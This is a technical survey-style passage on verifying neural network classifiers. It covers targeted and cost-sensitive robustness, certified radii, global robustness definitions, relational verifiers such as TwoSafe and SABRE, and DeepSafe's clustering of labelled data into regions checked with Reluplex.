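In return, the check is very fast. Leino and Fredrikson use Lipschitz constants to bound how much each difference between scores can change, and they report certifying Gopinath and colleagues' targeted safe regions for ACAS Xu in one pass through the network. The earlier method took hours, even on smaller networks. The times aren't directly comparable, though, because Leino and Fredrikson train their networks to suit the check, and these networks return no label when the check fails.

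### One query for each wrong label

A full safety check of a region takes one query for each wrong label. A digit classifier needs nine, and an ACAS Xu network, which chooses among five turning advisories, needs four. If the verifier proves every query, the region is label-constant. The queries don't depend on one another, so the verifier can run them in parallel. If it runs them in sequence, their order can affect how long the check takes, because a single counterexample shows that the region is not safe and the verifier can stop there.

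Gopinath and colleagues check the wrong labels in order of their score at the region's centre, highest first. They expect the first label to be the most likely source of a counterexample, and their solver usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists.

Guo and colleagues found that the best order also depends on the size of the region. They calculate bounds on every score over the whole ball, then rank each wrong label by its "affinity", which is

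(upper bound on the wrong label's score) − (lower bound on the expected label's score).

If a wrong label's affinity is negative, its score stays below the correct label's throughout the region, so it needs no further check. On [0, 0.6] in the traffic-light example, yellow has an affinity of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and red has 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so only yellow goes to the verifier.

In one of the paper's images of a 7, the network's second choice is 3. When each pixel can change by up to 3 units, the bounds rule out every wrong label at once. At 5 units, the labels 3, 9 and 2 remain to be checked, in that order. At 7 units, seven labels remain, with 9 first and 3 third. An order based only on the scores at the centre of the region would always start with 3.

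Most of the time saved comes from skipping labels that need no check. On a network with 48 ReLUs, Guo and colleagues' method cut one existing verifier's running time by more than 90% at a limit of 1 unit, and still proved robustness for the same 96 of 99 images. At a limit of 9 units, it saved no time. Its largest speedup was more than 200-fold, on a bigger network.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, vary the amount of computation for each label instead. Their procedure, CORE, first runs a fast verifier on a wrong label and runs slower, more precise ones only if the fast one fails. On a small digit network, it certified as many images as the slowest verifier alone and reduced the average time by up to 86.30%.

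These shortcuts suit a yes-or-no question about full robustness. CORE stops at the first label it can't resolve, and Guo and colleagues' program stops at the first counterexample. A user who wants targeted guarantees should let the remaining queries run, since some may still succeed.

### What partial results mean

Each query ends in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A query may get no answer because the solver ran out of time. Loose bounds can also leave the question open, as *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains.

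Suppose the expected advisory in an ACAS Xu region is "strong right". The solver rules out "strong left" and "weak left", finds a counterexample for "weak right", and times out on "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

- The network never advises a left turn in this region.
- Ties aside, the region is not safe for "strong right", because "weak right" beats it somewhere.
- At the counterexample, the network outputs "weak right" or "clear of conflict". Running the network on that one input shows which.
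- Elsewhere in the region, "clear of conflict" may or may not occur.

(These networks give the best advisory the *lowest* score, so the inequalities in this section have to be reversed for them.)

The guarantee against left turns holds however the other queries end. Gopinath and colleagues obtained guarantees of this kind for nine of the 40 aircraft regions they checked. In those nine, the solver ruled out some labels and timed out on the rest. Their solver tends to find counterexamples quickly, so a timeout may make a counterexample somewhat less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that none exists.

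Even if a query fails or is unresolved, it may still be possible to prove that the network never outputs the target label in the region. The target may lose to a third label throughout the region, as red does to yellow. The verifier can also split the region and use a different label to beat the target in each piece. For example, green beats red on [0, 0.6] and yellow beats red on [0.6, 1], and proving both shows that the network never outputs red on [0, 1].

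### Errors with unequal costs

Targeted guarantees are most useful when some errors matter much more than others. Gopinath and colleagues' traffic-light rule forbids confusing red and green but may tolerate yellow for green. It requires two guarantees, one that excludes the label red from regions of green lights and one that excludes green from regions of red lights. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. Mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable, but mistaking it for a car is not, because they judge errors by how the vehicle then drives.

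Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, consider a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction time will be slow, medium or fast. A targeted check could prove that the network never assigns the label "slow" to inputs near a "fast" example. They describe this as ruling out the worst-case prediction, but which prediction is worst depends on how the car uses it. If the car hands control only to drivers predicted to react quickly, labelling a slow driver "fast" is the more dangerous mistake, and ruling it out requires a separate proof around "slow" examples.

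*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) records such judgements in a cost matrix. The entry C(j, k) is the cost if an attacker alters an input of class j so that the network labels it k. In the simplest version, an entry is 1 if the error matters and 0 if it does not. An input of class j counts as certified if the lower bound on the margin of j over k is at least zero for every k with C(j, k) = 1. Apart from ties, this is the pairwise form applied to several target labels at once, in a ball around one input.

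Zhang and Evans also use the matrix in training. To the usual loss, which rewards correct labels, they add a penalty for each training input of class j:

log(1 + Σₖ C(j, k) · exp(−J(j, k))),

where J(j, k) is the lower bound on the margin of j over k. The penalty is large when a costly error has a low or negative bound. Errors with zero cost drop out of the sum, so the penalty does nothing to prevent them.

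One test of targeted robustness used handwritten digits and an L∞ radius of 0.2. A network trained to give every error equal weight misclassified 3.39% of the test images and lacked a full certificate for 13.80%. The certification failures varied by digit and wrong label. The method could not rule out the label 9 for 10.08% of the fours, compared with 0.92% of the zeros for the label 2.

Zhang and Evans then trained a network specifically to stop other digits from being labelled 1. Among 8,865 test images of other digits, the number without a proof fell from 198 to 12. The network's ordinary error rate also fell slightly, to 3.29%. A missing proof does not mean that a successful attack exists, so the true numbers of adversarial examples may be lower than 198 and 12, although Zhang and Evans use that term for all of these images.

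The gain shrinks as the list of important errors grows. When every error on an odd digit counted as important, which is half of all possible confusions, the share of images without a proof fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%. One would expect this if the method works by concentrating the network's limited capacity on a few errors.

Costs can also vary with the severity of the error. For a forger who alters the digits on a cheque, Zhang and Evans set the cost to the square of the difference between the digits, so changing a 1 to a 9 has a cost of 64 and changing an 8 to a 9 has a cost of 1. When only changes to a higher digit counted, training with these costs reduced the average cost per image from 2.245 to 0.947, while the ordinary error rate rose from 3.39% to 3.47%.

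### Larger networks and certified radii

Zhang and Evans's method is practical only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the idea to larger ones. Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times and outputs the label that the network gives most often. If pₖ is the probability that a noisy copy gets label k, the expected label stays ahead of t within an L2 distance of

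(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pₗ) − Φ⁻¹(pₜ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The ordinary certified radius has the same formula with the runner-up's probability in place of pₜ, so the targeted radius is at least as large.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a green light as green 70% of the time, yellow 28% and red 2%. The ordinary radius is about 0.28, but the radius for red is about 0.64. In practice, the program estimates these probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of with certainty.

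On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with one specific error to guard against, Xin and colleagues certified 92.4% of the relevant images, compared with 58.0% for the best of four standard training methods. In a direct comparison at a smaller radius, their method's main advantage over Zhang and Evans's older one was higher overall accuracy, at 80.9% against 61.2%. Certified robustness was nearly the same, at 93.5% against 92.4%.

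Results on photographs of skin lesions were less encouraging. Xin and colleagues weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Their method certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images, compared with 21.7% for the next best method. But even without an attack, the network recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions. This kind of certificate applies only to images the network classifies correctly, so it can't help with the majority of malignant lesions, which the network missed.

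With only two classes, each input has a single wrong label, so ruling it out amounts to full robustness. The harm from each type of error then determines which class to protect. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this case and certifies only inputs that the classifier assigns to the sensitive class. With more classes, an average robustness score can hide a poorly protected class. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) split a certified robustness score by class and measure how unequal the results are. This breakdown can reveal a weakly protected class, but it doesn't identify which confusions would do harm.

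### Which labels to rule out

Targeted robustness rules out one harmful label but may leave another that is just as bad. If an aircraft should turn sharply right, a proof that rules out "strong left" still allows "weak left" and "clear of conflict", either of which might be as dangerous if another aircraft is close by. Even mistaking a green light for yellow could cause an accident if the car brakes hard in front of other traffic.

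This is a fair objection to any single exclusion, and a verifier can't resolve it, because the harm depends on how the rest of the system uses each label. Someone who knows the application has to list every error that matters, and the proof has to cover the whole list. Setting an entry in the cost matrix to zero is a claim that needs a reason, and the reason may differ between uses. In security, a zero can mean that no attacker would gain from the error, but the same error can still hurt someone when it happens by accident.

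The experiments do not supply these reasons. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their image collections have no obvious cost matrix, so their results show that training can follow a given matrix, sensible or not. Xin and colleagues' ratio of ten to one reflects the greater danger of missing a malignant tumour, but a hospital might well choose a different ratio.

Mistakes in the matrix are easier to correct in verification than in training. If an engineer learns that a supposedly harmless error is dangerous, they can run one more verification query on the same network. But if the network was trained with a zero for that error, the penalty did not discourage it, and the new query may fail.

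A cost matrix also gives each pair of classes the same cost everywhere in the input space. Region guarantees can be more specific because an engineer can choose different target labels for different regions. For example, wrongly advising "clear of conflict" may be tolerable when the other aircraft is far away but unacceptable when it is near. Distance is one of the inputs to ACAS Xu, so an engineer can define regions by distance and require the stricter guarantee only at close range.

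## How a region guarantee differs from certificates at points and from global robustness

A region guarantee states that a rule, such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' at close range", holds for every input in a region. Researchers also prove two other kinds of statement about classifiers, certificates at single points and global robustness. All three cover infinitely many inputs, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in what the user fixes beforehand and what the verifier must prove.

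| Guarantee | The user fixes | The verifier proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point-wise certificate | An input x₀ and a radius ε | f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε |
| Label-constant region | A region R and a label l | f(x) = l for every x in R |
| Global robustness, simplest version | A domain D and a distance ε | f(x) = f(x′) for every x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε |

A safe region requires f(x) = l for every x in R and assumes that the true label is l throughout R. A targeted safe region requires only f(x) ≠ t in place of f(x) = l.

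A single input can disprove a certificate at a point or a region guarantee, but disproving global robustness takes a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to follow two runs of the network and track how they relate. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call global robustness a 2-safety property and note that verifying it takes much more computation.

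### A certificate already covers a region

A point-wise certificate is also a region guarantee, because it proves that the label is f(x₀) throughout a ball. Gopinath and colleagues contrast their guarantees for all points in a region with earlier techniques for individual points. This contrast is fair to attacks but less fair to earlier verifiers, which also proved their results for every point in a ball. The two kinds of guarantee differ in how people choose the region and what they do with the result.

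A certificate at a point covers a ball centred on an existing input, usually a test image, and in most benchmarks every ball has the same radius. A region can instead be defined by a group of similar inputs or by a range of physical quantities, such as distance and speed, and it need not be a ball.

A certificate also uses whatever label the network gives to x₀, while a region's label comes from labelled data or an expert. Suppose a network labels every image in a region of twos as "seven". A verifier can then certify the label "seven" for each image deep inside the region, but checking the region for the label "two" fails immediately.

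A certificate covers a ball of slightly altered copies around a test image, whereas a region is meant to contain inputs that nobody has collected yet. So papers on certificates usually report the percentage of test inputs certified, and papers on regions list the result for each region.

### What a safe ball guarantees at its other points

Every input strictly inside a safe ball has a certificate of its own. Let the ball have centre cen and radius r, and let x be an input at distance d from the centre, with d < r. If x′ lies within r − d of x, the triangle inequality gives

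‖x′ − cen‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − cen‖ ≤ (r − d) + d = r.

So x′ is also in the ball and has the same label as x. This makes the certified radius at x at least r − d, measured with the same distance as the ball. For a region of another shape, the certified radius is at least the distance from x to the nearest point outside the region. In a box with L∞ distance, this is the smallest gap between x and any face.

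An input may be farther from the nearest label change than the region guarantees. In the small network from the first section, [−1, 1] is a label-constant ball with centre 0 and radius 1, so an input of 0.75 has a certified radius of at least 0.25. But the label doesn't change until 4/3, which is about 0.58 away.

In high dimensions, r − d is usually tiny. Shrinking a ball in n dimensions by a factor s multiplies its volume by sⁿ, so an input drawn uniformly from the ball lies within s·r of the centre with probability sⁿ. In five dimensions, half of such inputs have d above 0.87r, which leaves a radius of less than 0.13r. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST handwritten digit, half have d above 0.999r. With L∞ distance, a single pixel that differs from the centre by r makes r − d zero. A large safe ball therefore fixes the label of every input in it but may guarantee only a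 tiny radius around a typical one.

### Certified accuracy as a statistic

Certified robust accuracy is an estimate about a population of inputs. Brau and colleagues first define robust accuracy at radius ε as a probability:

P(f(X) = Y and f is ε-robust at X),

where X is a random input and Y its label. Certified robust accuracy estimates this probability from a test set. The estimate tends to be too low, because an incomplete method fails to certify some robust inputs.

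Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 inputs at random from the same source as future inputs and certifies 9,000 of them. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, so the method would certify about 90% of future inputs, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 100 inputs, the margin would be about six points. The calculation doesn't hold if future inputs come from a different source, or if the researcher picked the network because it did well on these inputs.

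Even a precise percentage does not show which new inputs would get a certificate. An engineer with one new image knows that about nine in ten images like it would get one, but has to run the verifier to find out whether this image does. The failures may also be spread unevenly across classes. For example, a thousand failures among 10,000 digits could include nearly every image of a four.

The percentage also describes only one trained network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracies was only 0.057 points, but at an L∞ limit of 0.007, the share of 100 test digits with a certificate averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation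 was 11.8 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in each was between 2.04 and 9.85 points.

Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss, and networks trained for certification may vary less. Their verifier also stopped after five minutes per input, so some of the spread may come from how hard the networks are to verify. Still, their result is a good reason not to credit a new training method with a gain of a few points measured on one network.

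Choosing the best of several networks may not help with new data. Le and Cao split the 100 inputs into halves and compared how the networks did on each half. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966. For the Mars pictures, it was as low as 0.311, although some of that could be noise because there were ten networks and 50 inputs in each half.

### Certifying a new input or looking it up

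One option is to certify each new input when it arrives. The time this takes depends heavily on the method. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only a single forward pass, while a complete verifier can take much longer. In one experiment in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), an existing verifier took between 27 and 36 hours for 100 digits, or about 16 to 22 minutes each.

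The other option is to run the slow proofs once, before deployment, store the verified regions and check whether the new input lies in one. Checking a ball takes one distance calculation, and checking a box in n dimensions takes 2n comparisons. If the input lies in a stored ball of radius r, at distance d from its center, it also has a certified radius of r − d without another proof.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a certificate at a point does not reveal an attack, because an input that an attacker has already altered to mislead the network can also have a certificate. With a stored region, someone chose the label before the input arrived, so an input inside the region gets the correct label as long as the true label is constant there.

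But a stored region gives no guarantee for inputs outside it, while certification can be attempted for any input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe an earlier technique, shared certificates, that combines stored results with certification. It verifies balls around a large set of training inputs, often several thousand, and generalises the intermediate results into templates at a middle layer of the network. For a new input, the verifier works layer by layer as usual and stops early if its current result fits inside a template. If no template fits, it continues as usual, so it can still certify every input it could certify without templates. Building the templates takes hours, but the technique made verification at most 1.21 times as fast.

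### How much of the input space regions can cover

If each of an input's n coordinates lies between 0 and 1, the possible inputs form the unit cube. An L∞ ball of radius ρ is a cube of side 2ρ with volume (2ρ)ⁿ, so covering every possible input takes at least (1/(2ρ))ⁿ verified balls.

| Dimensions | Radius | Balls needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.05 | 10⁵ |
| 784 | 0.1 | 5⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁵⁴⁸ |

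ACAS Xu has five inputs, which is a manageable number of dimensions. At one second per ball, 100,000 proofs would take about 28 hours. Some proofs would fail even for a perfect classifier, because a ball that crosses a boundary between two classes includes inputs with different labels. Splitting these balls reduces the uncovered volume, but some of the smaller balls will still cross the boundary.

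For images, larger balls don't solve the problem. The unit cube in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners (about 10²³⁶), one for each image made only of fully black and fully white pixels. Any two corners differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so a ball with a radius below 0.5 contains at most one corner. Covering the cube therefore takes at least 10²³⁶ such balls.

These numbers are less discouraging than they sound, because volume is a poor measure for images. An image drawn uniformly from the cube looks like static. In a typical handwritten digit, well over half the pixels are nearly black background, but fewer than one in 10¹⁷³ uniformly drawn images has at least half its pixels below 0.1. Images that look anything like digits therefore occupy a negligible part of the cube. A set of regions could contain every handwritten digit and have almost no volume, or fill most of the cube without containing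 any digits.

The useful quantity is the regions' probability mass, the chance that an input from actual use falls in one of them. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real photographs or handwriting, so this chance has to be estimated from data. An engineer can collect fresh inputs from the place where the system will work, leave them out of the search for regions, and count how many fall inside the regions. The margin of error comes from the same formula as for certified accuracy. The engineer needs to repeat the estimate if the inputs change, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner.

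Certificates for small balls around test images cover almost no new images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distance from each MNIST test image to the closest other one, and the smallest distance was 0.33. Suppose a verifier certifies a ball of radius 0.1 around each of the 10,000 test images. If we treat each image in turn as a new input, none of the other 9,999 balls contains it. A network can therefore have a certified accuracy of 90% at this radius while its stored certificates cover practically no new images. The 90% is the share of new images that would get a certificate if someone ran the verifier on them.

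### Verifying many balls together

A test set still needs thousands of separate proofs, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, BaVerLy, reduces the computation by handling similar balls in small batches. It groups images of the same class that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It computes bounds for each ball separately up to a middle layer, where the network's representations of images of the same class tend to be more similar than their pixels. From there, a mixed-integer program checks the whole batch at once.

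If the program finds no counterexample, every ball in the batch is robust. Otherwise it identifies one suspicious ball, which BaVerLy verifies separately while the rest of the batch continues. The method is complete because it eventually determines whether each ball is robust. It also adjusts the batch size based on which sizes have saved time so far.

The networks had 500 to 7,144 ReLUs. On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the balls one at a time. The largest speedup was on a digit network with 500 ReLUs, where it cut the total time from about 24 hours to 6. This is useful, but verification still takes exponential time in the worst case. The networks were also modest, and the one for colour photographs classified only 48% of images correctly.

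In one comparison, a variant of BaVerLy enclosed each batch of balls in the smallest box that contained it in the input space, instead of joining the balls at a middle layer. In ten hours the variant proved at most two of 100 balls robust, because the boxes contained too many inputs that were in none of the balls. BaVerLy itself settled all 98 balls around correctly classified images in 1.36 hours. Verifying a group of balls is therefore much easier than verifying one convex region around them. BaVerLy still produces a list of certificates at known points, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about unseen balls.

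### Why the simplest global property fails

Global robustness seems to avoid the coverage problem altogether, because it applies to every input in the domain. The simplest version requires that

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Gopinath and colleagues call global robustness naive, since it fails for nearby inputs on opposite sides of a legitimate boundary between classes. No useful classifier satisfies it on an ordinary domain such as a box. Suppose the property holds for some ε > 0, and take any two inputs a and b. Divide the straight line from a to b into steps no longer than ε. The two ends of each step have the same label, so f(a) = f(b). Since a and b were arbitrary, the classifier gives every input the same label.

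The result extends to any connected domain D, meaning one that does not split into two disjoint non-empty open parts. Let A be the set of inputs in D with the same label as a. Under the naive property, every input in D within ε of a member of A is also in A, so A is open in D. The same argument shows that the rest of D is open. Because D is connected and A contains a, the rest must be empty, so every input in D has the same label as a.

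By the same argument, the naive property holds on a connected region R exactly when the classifier gives every point in R the same label. A region guarantee can therefore be seen as global robustness on a part of the domain that contains no boundary.

Rounding pixel values does not make global robustness useful. In an ordinary digital image, each pixel has 256 levels, 1/255 apart. Any image can be turned into any other by changing one pixel by one level at a time, so for every ε of at least 1/255, the property forces a classifier to give all images the same label. For a smaller ε, no two different images are within ε of each other, so every classifier satisfies the property trivially. A classifier with several labels can satisfy it for a useful ε only if the domain consists of pieces more than ε apart. Defining such a domain would require a precise description of which images are valid, and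 we don't have one.

### Versions that allow boundaries

Several weaker definitions allow the label to change somewhere. Each sets a condition on every pair x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Here conf(x) is the network's confidence at x, its largest softmax probability, and τ is a threshold.

| Version | What must hold for the pair |
| --- | --- |
| Asymmetric confidence | If conf(x) > τ, then f(x) = f(x′) |
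| Symmetric confidence | If conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then f(x) = f(x′) |
| Output difference | \|sₖ(x) − sₖ(x′)\| ≤ δ for a chosen output k |
| Abstention | f(x) = f(x′), or the classifier gives no label to at least one of them |

Athavale and colleagues introduced the symmetric version because they thought the asymmetric one was often too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and a small change to the picture switches the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. The asymmetric version with τ = 0.8 counts this as a violation. The symmetric version allows it, on the grounds that a sensible user would not act on a 60%-confidence label.

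A network with one input x and scores x and 0 shows how the asymmetric and symmetric versions differ. It gives label 0 when x is positive and label 1 when x is negative, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 only when |x| is above ln 3, or about 1.10. A confident input is therefore more than 1.10 from the boundary, so the asymmetric version holds for every ε up to 1.10. Two confident inputs with different labels are more than 2.20 apart, so the symmetric version holds up to 2.20. At ε = 1.5 only the symmetric version holds. The pair 1.2 and −0.2 violates the asymmetric one, because the network is 77% confident at 1.2 but gives the other label, with 55% confidence, at −0.2.

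The symmetric version is the same as abstention if the classifier gives no label whenever its confidence is τ or less. Cullen and colleagues describe abstention as widening the infinitely thin boundary between classes into a gap at least ε across. On a convex domain, point-wise certificates can create such a gap if the classifier abstains wherever its certified radius is below ε/2. If two inputs within ε of each other both get a label, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so both have the midpoint's label.

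Once the asymmetric version is proved, certifying a new input takes only one forward pass to check its confidence. If the confidence is above τ, the input has a certified radius of ε within the domain. A bound δ on output difference gives a similar test if it holds for every score. Moving an input by up to ε then lowers the top score by at most δ and raises any other score by at most δ, so the label stays the same if the input's smallest margin exceeds 2δ.

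None of these versions involves the true label, so even a classifier that gives every input the same label and scores satisfies all of them. A network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies both confidence versions because they don't apply to any of its inputs. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. If we double the scores in the example, every label stays the same, but the network reaches 75% confidence at half the distance from the boundary, and both limits on ε are halved. A result for a given τ is therefore of little use unless we also know the share of realistic inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds τ.

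### Proofs about pairs of inputs

Athavale and colleagues' verifier, TwoSafe, proves both confidence versions using zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ, where c is a centre, the gᵢ are fixed vectors called generators, and each aᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. An affine step maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative adds a new generator to account for the approximation error.

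TwoSafe follows one zonotope for each of the two runs and another for the difference between them. Tracking the difference directly gives tighter bounds than subtracting the two sets at the end, for the same reason that simplifying the margin helped in the interval example. The difficulty is to describe all pairs of nearby inputs at the start. For one coordinate between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

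x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b′,

where a, b and b′ range independently from −1 to 1. The shared a moves both inputs together across the interval, while b and b′ move them separately by a small amount. The difference is 0.05(b − b′), which is never more than 0.1 in size. Athavale and colleagues prove that this form produces exactly the pairs in the interval that differ by at most ε.

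At the output, linear programs check whether one run can confidently give one label while the other gives a different one. If the bounds are too loose to decide, TwoSafe splits the range of a generator. Splitting the range of a at zero produces the overlapping intervals [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and every nearby pair lies within at least one of them. Cutting the interval in half at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51.

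Athavale and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 with a two-hour limit. A proof at a lower threshold is stronger because it applies to more inputs.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Lowest τ proved, asymmetric | Lowest τ proved, symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
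| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

This is a large advance, since earlier work on confidence-based global robustness handled at most 15 ReLUs. On the larger networks, the comparison tool ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. But the guarantees are narrower than the word "global" suggests. An ε of 0.001 is tiny for inputs on a scale from −1 to 1. For the activity network at ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found a real violation of the symmetric version at τ = 0.6. The ACAS Xu proof covers only part of the network's domain, a box 0.08 wide in one coordinate and 0.05 wide in two others.

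*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the output-difference version. Its program, SABRE, first runs RaVeN, an existing approximate verifier for relations between runs. If RaVeN's result is inconclusive, SABRE splits the problem and repeats the check on each part.

SABRE splits on whether the input to a ReLU is larger in the first run or in the second, whereas an ordinary verifier would split on whether one ReLU is on or off. If Δ is the difference between the two inputs, the difference between the ReLU's outputs always lies between 0 and Δ. A linear program has to relax this condition when the sign of Δ is unknown, but can use 0 and Δ directly as bounds once the sign is fixed. The method remains incomplete because it may still be undecided whether the ReLU is on or off in either run.

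Fukuda and colleagues tested 817 problems on networks for ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR) and traffic signs. The networks had 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN alone settled 115 problems and SABRE settled another 204, so about 61% remained open. On the ACAS Xu network, SABRE settled 67 problems that RaVeN had not, compared with 12 for the better of two methods that split on individual ReLUs.

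On the CIFAR network the order reversed, with the better individual method settling 31 problems and SABRE 23. At ε = 1/256 the individual methods settled 16 problems each and SABRE 5, but at 3/256 they settled 4 each and SABRE 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR network's many undecided ReLUs, each of which contributes little when the two inputs are very close. That seems plausible, since a small ε leaves little difference between the runs for SABRE to split on.

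In all of the image problems, the domain was a small ball around one seed image, with an L∞ radius of at most 12/256, or about 0.047. A proof therefore covers pairs of altered copies of the same picture. The largest radius is about a seventh of the distance from one MNIST test image to its closest neighbour.

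## Finding candidate regions by clustering labelled data

A verifier can check a region only after someone has chosen the region and the label its inputs should receive. An engineer can sometimes do this by hand, for example by limiting the distance and speed of another aircraft, but nobody can write such limits for the pixels of a handwritten "two". DeepSafe, a program by Gopinath and colleagues, finds its regions from labelled data instead. It groups nearby inputs that share a label, draws a ball around each group and has a verifier check the ball.

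### From labelled inputs to balls

DeepSafe builds on k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with k points called centroids and assigns every input to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its inputs, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Ordinary k-means ignores labels and leaves the choice of k to the user. DeepSafe's version, label-guided k-means, uses the labels to choose k and to decide when to stop:

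1. Run k-means on all the inputs, with k equal to the number of labels.
2. If a cluster contains more than one label, run k-means on that cluster alone, with k equal to the number of labels in it.
3. Repeat step 2 until every cluster contains a single label, which becomes the cluster's label l.

This can't succeed if two identical inputs have different labels, because no clustering separates them.

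Gopinath and colleagues set the radius of each cluster's ball to r, the average distance from the centroid to the cluster's inputs, rather than the largest distance. Data may be sparse near the cluster's edges, and the true label could be different there, so a smaller ball is more likely to have one correct label throughout (Hypothesis 1). They then calculate each cluster's density as n/r, where n is the number of inputs in it, and send the densest clusters to the verifier.

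Suppose each input is a single number. The inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 have label A, and 6, 7 and 8 have label B. Starting from centroids at 0 and 10, k-means puts 0 to 3 in one cluster and 6, 7, 8 and 10 in the other. The second cluster contains both labels, so DeepSafe runs k-means on it again. Starting from centroids at 7 and 10, k-means separates the three Bs from the A.

| Cluster | Label | Centroid | Largest distance | Average distance r | Density n/r | Region to verify |
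| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 7, 8 | B | 7 | 1 | 0.67 | 4.5 | [6.33, 7.67] |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | [0.5, 2.5] |
| 10 | A | 10 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | None |

For the densest cluster, the verifier looks for an input in [6.33, 7.67] where A scores at least as high as B. Suppose the network labels all eight known inputs correctly but outputs A between 7.4 and 7.5. The verifier then returns an input such as 7.45, and a person decides whether B was the right answer there. If the error lay between 7.8 and 7.9, the verifier would prove the region safe and miss the error, even though it lies between two known inputs labelled B. The average radius also leaves out 0, 3, 6 and 8, which are four of the seven inputs in the two larger clusters.

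The outcome depends on where k-means starts. If the second run starts from 6 and 7 instead, it settles on {6, 7} and {8, 10}. The cluster {8, 10} still contains both labels, so DeepSafe splits it into two single inputs. There are now two clusters with no region, and nothing near 8 gets checked.

Even a cluster with only one label can produce a ball that contains another label. For example, two As might lie at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and two Bs at (0, 7) and (0, 17). K-means can settle on the centroids (0, 0) and (0, 12), which separate the labels. But the average distance from the centroid in the A cluster is 10, so a ball with that radius contains the B at (0, 7). If the network correctly labels that point B, the verifier may return it as a counterexample. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that using the average distance as the radius, instead of the largest, can exclude such overlaps, but here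 the two are equal. Comparing each ball with the whole dataset before verification would catch these cases with little computation.

Distances also depend on the units of the inputs. ACAS Xu takes a distance in feet and angles in radians. Without rescaling, a change of one foot would count as much as a change of one radian, or about 57 degrees.

### The query and the wrong ball

For a ball with centre cen, radius r and label l, DeepSafe runs one query for each wrong label t. The solver, Reluplex, searches for an input x with

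‖x − cen‖₁ ≤ r and sₜ(x) ≥ sₗ(x),

where ‖·‖₁ is L1 distance. If no query has a solution, DeepSafe reports the ball as safe. DeepSafe also gives Reluplex a lower and an upper bound for each input. In a small ball, these bounds often fix a ReLU as on or off, so the solver doesn't have to split on it.

The distance in this query can differ from the one used for clustering. Gopinath and colleagues clustered the aircraft data with L2 distance, but Reluplex can't represent the curved boundary of an L2 ball exactly, so they checked the L1 ball of the same radius instead.

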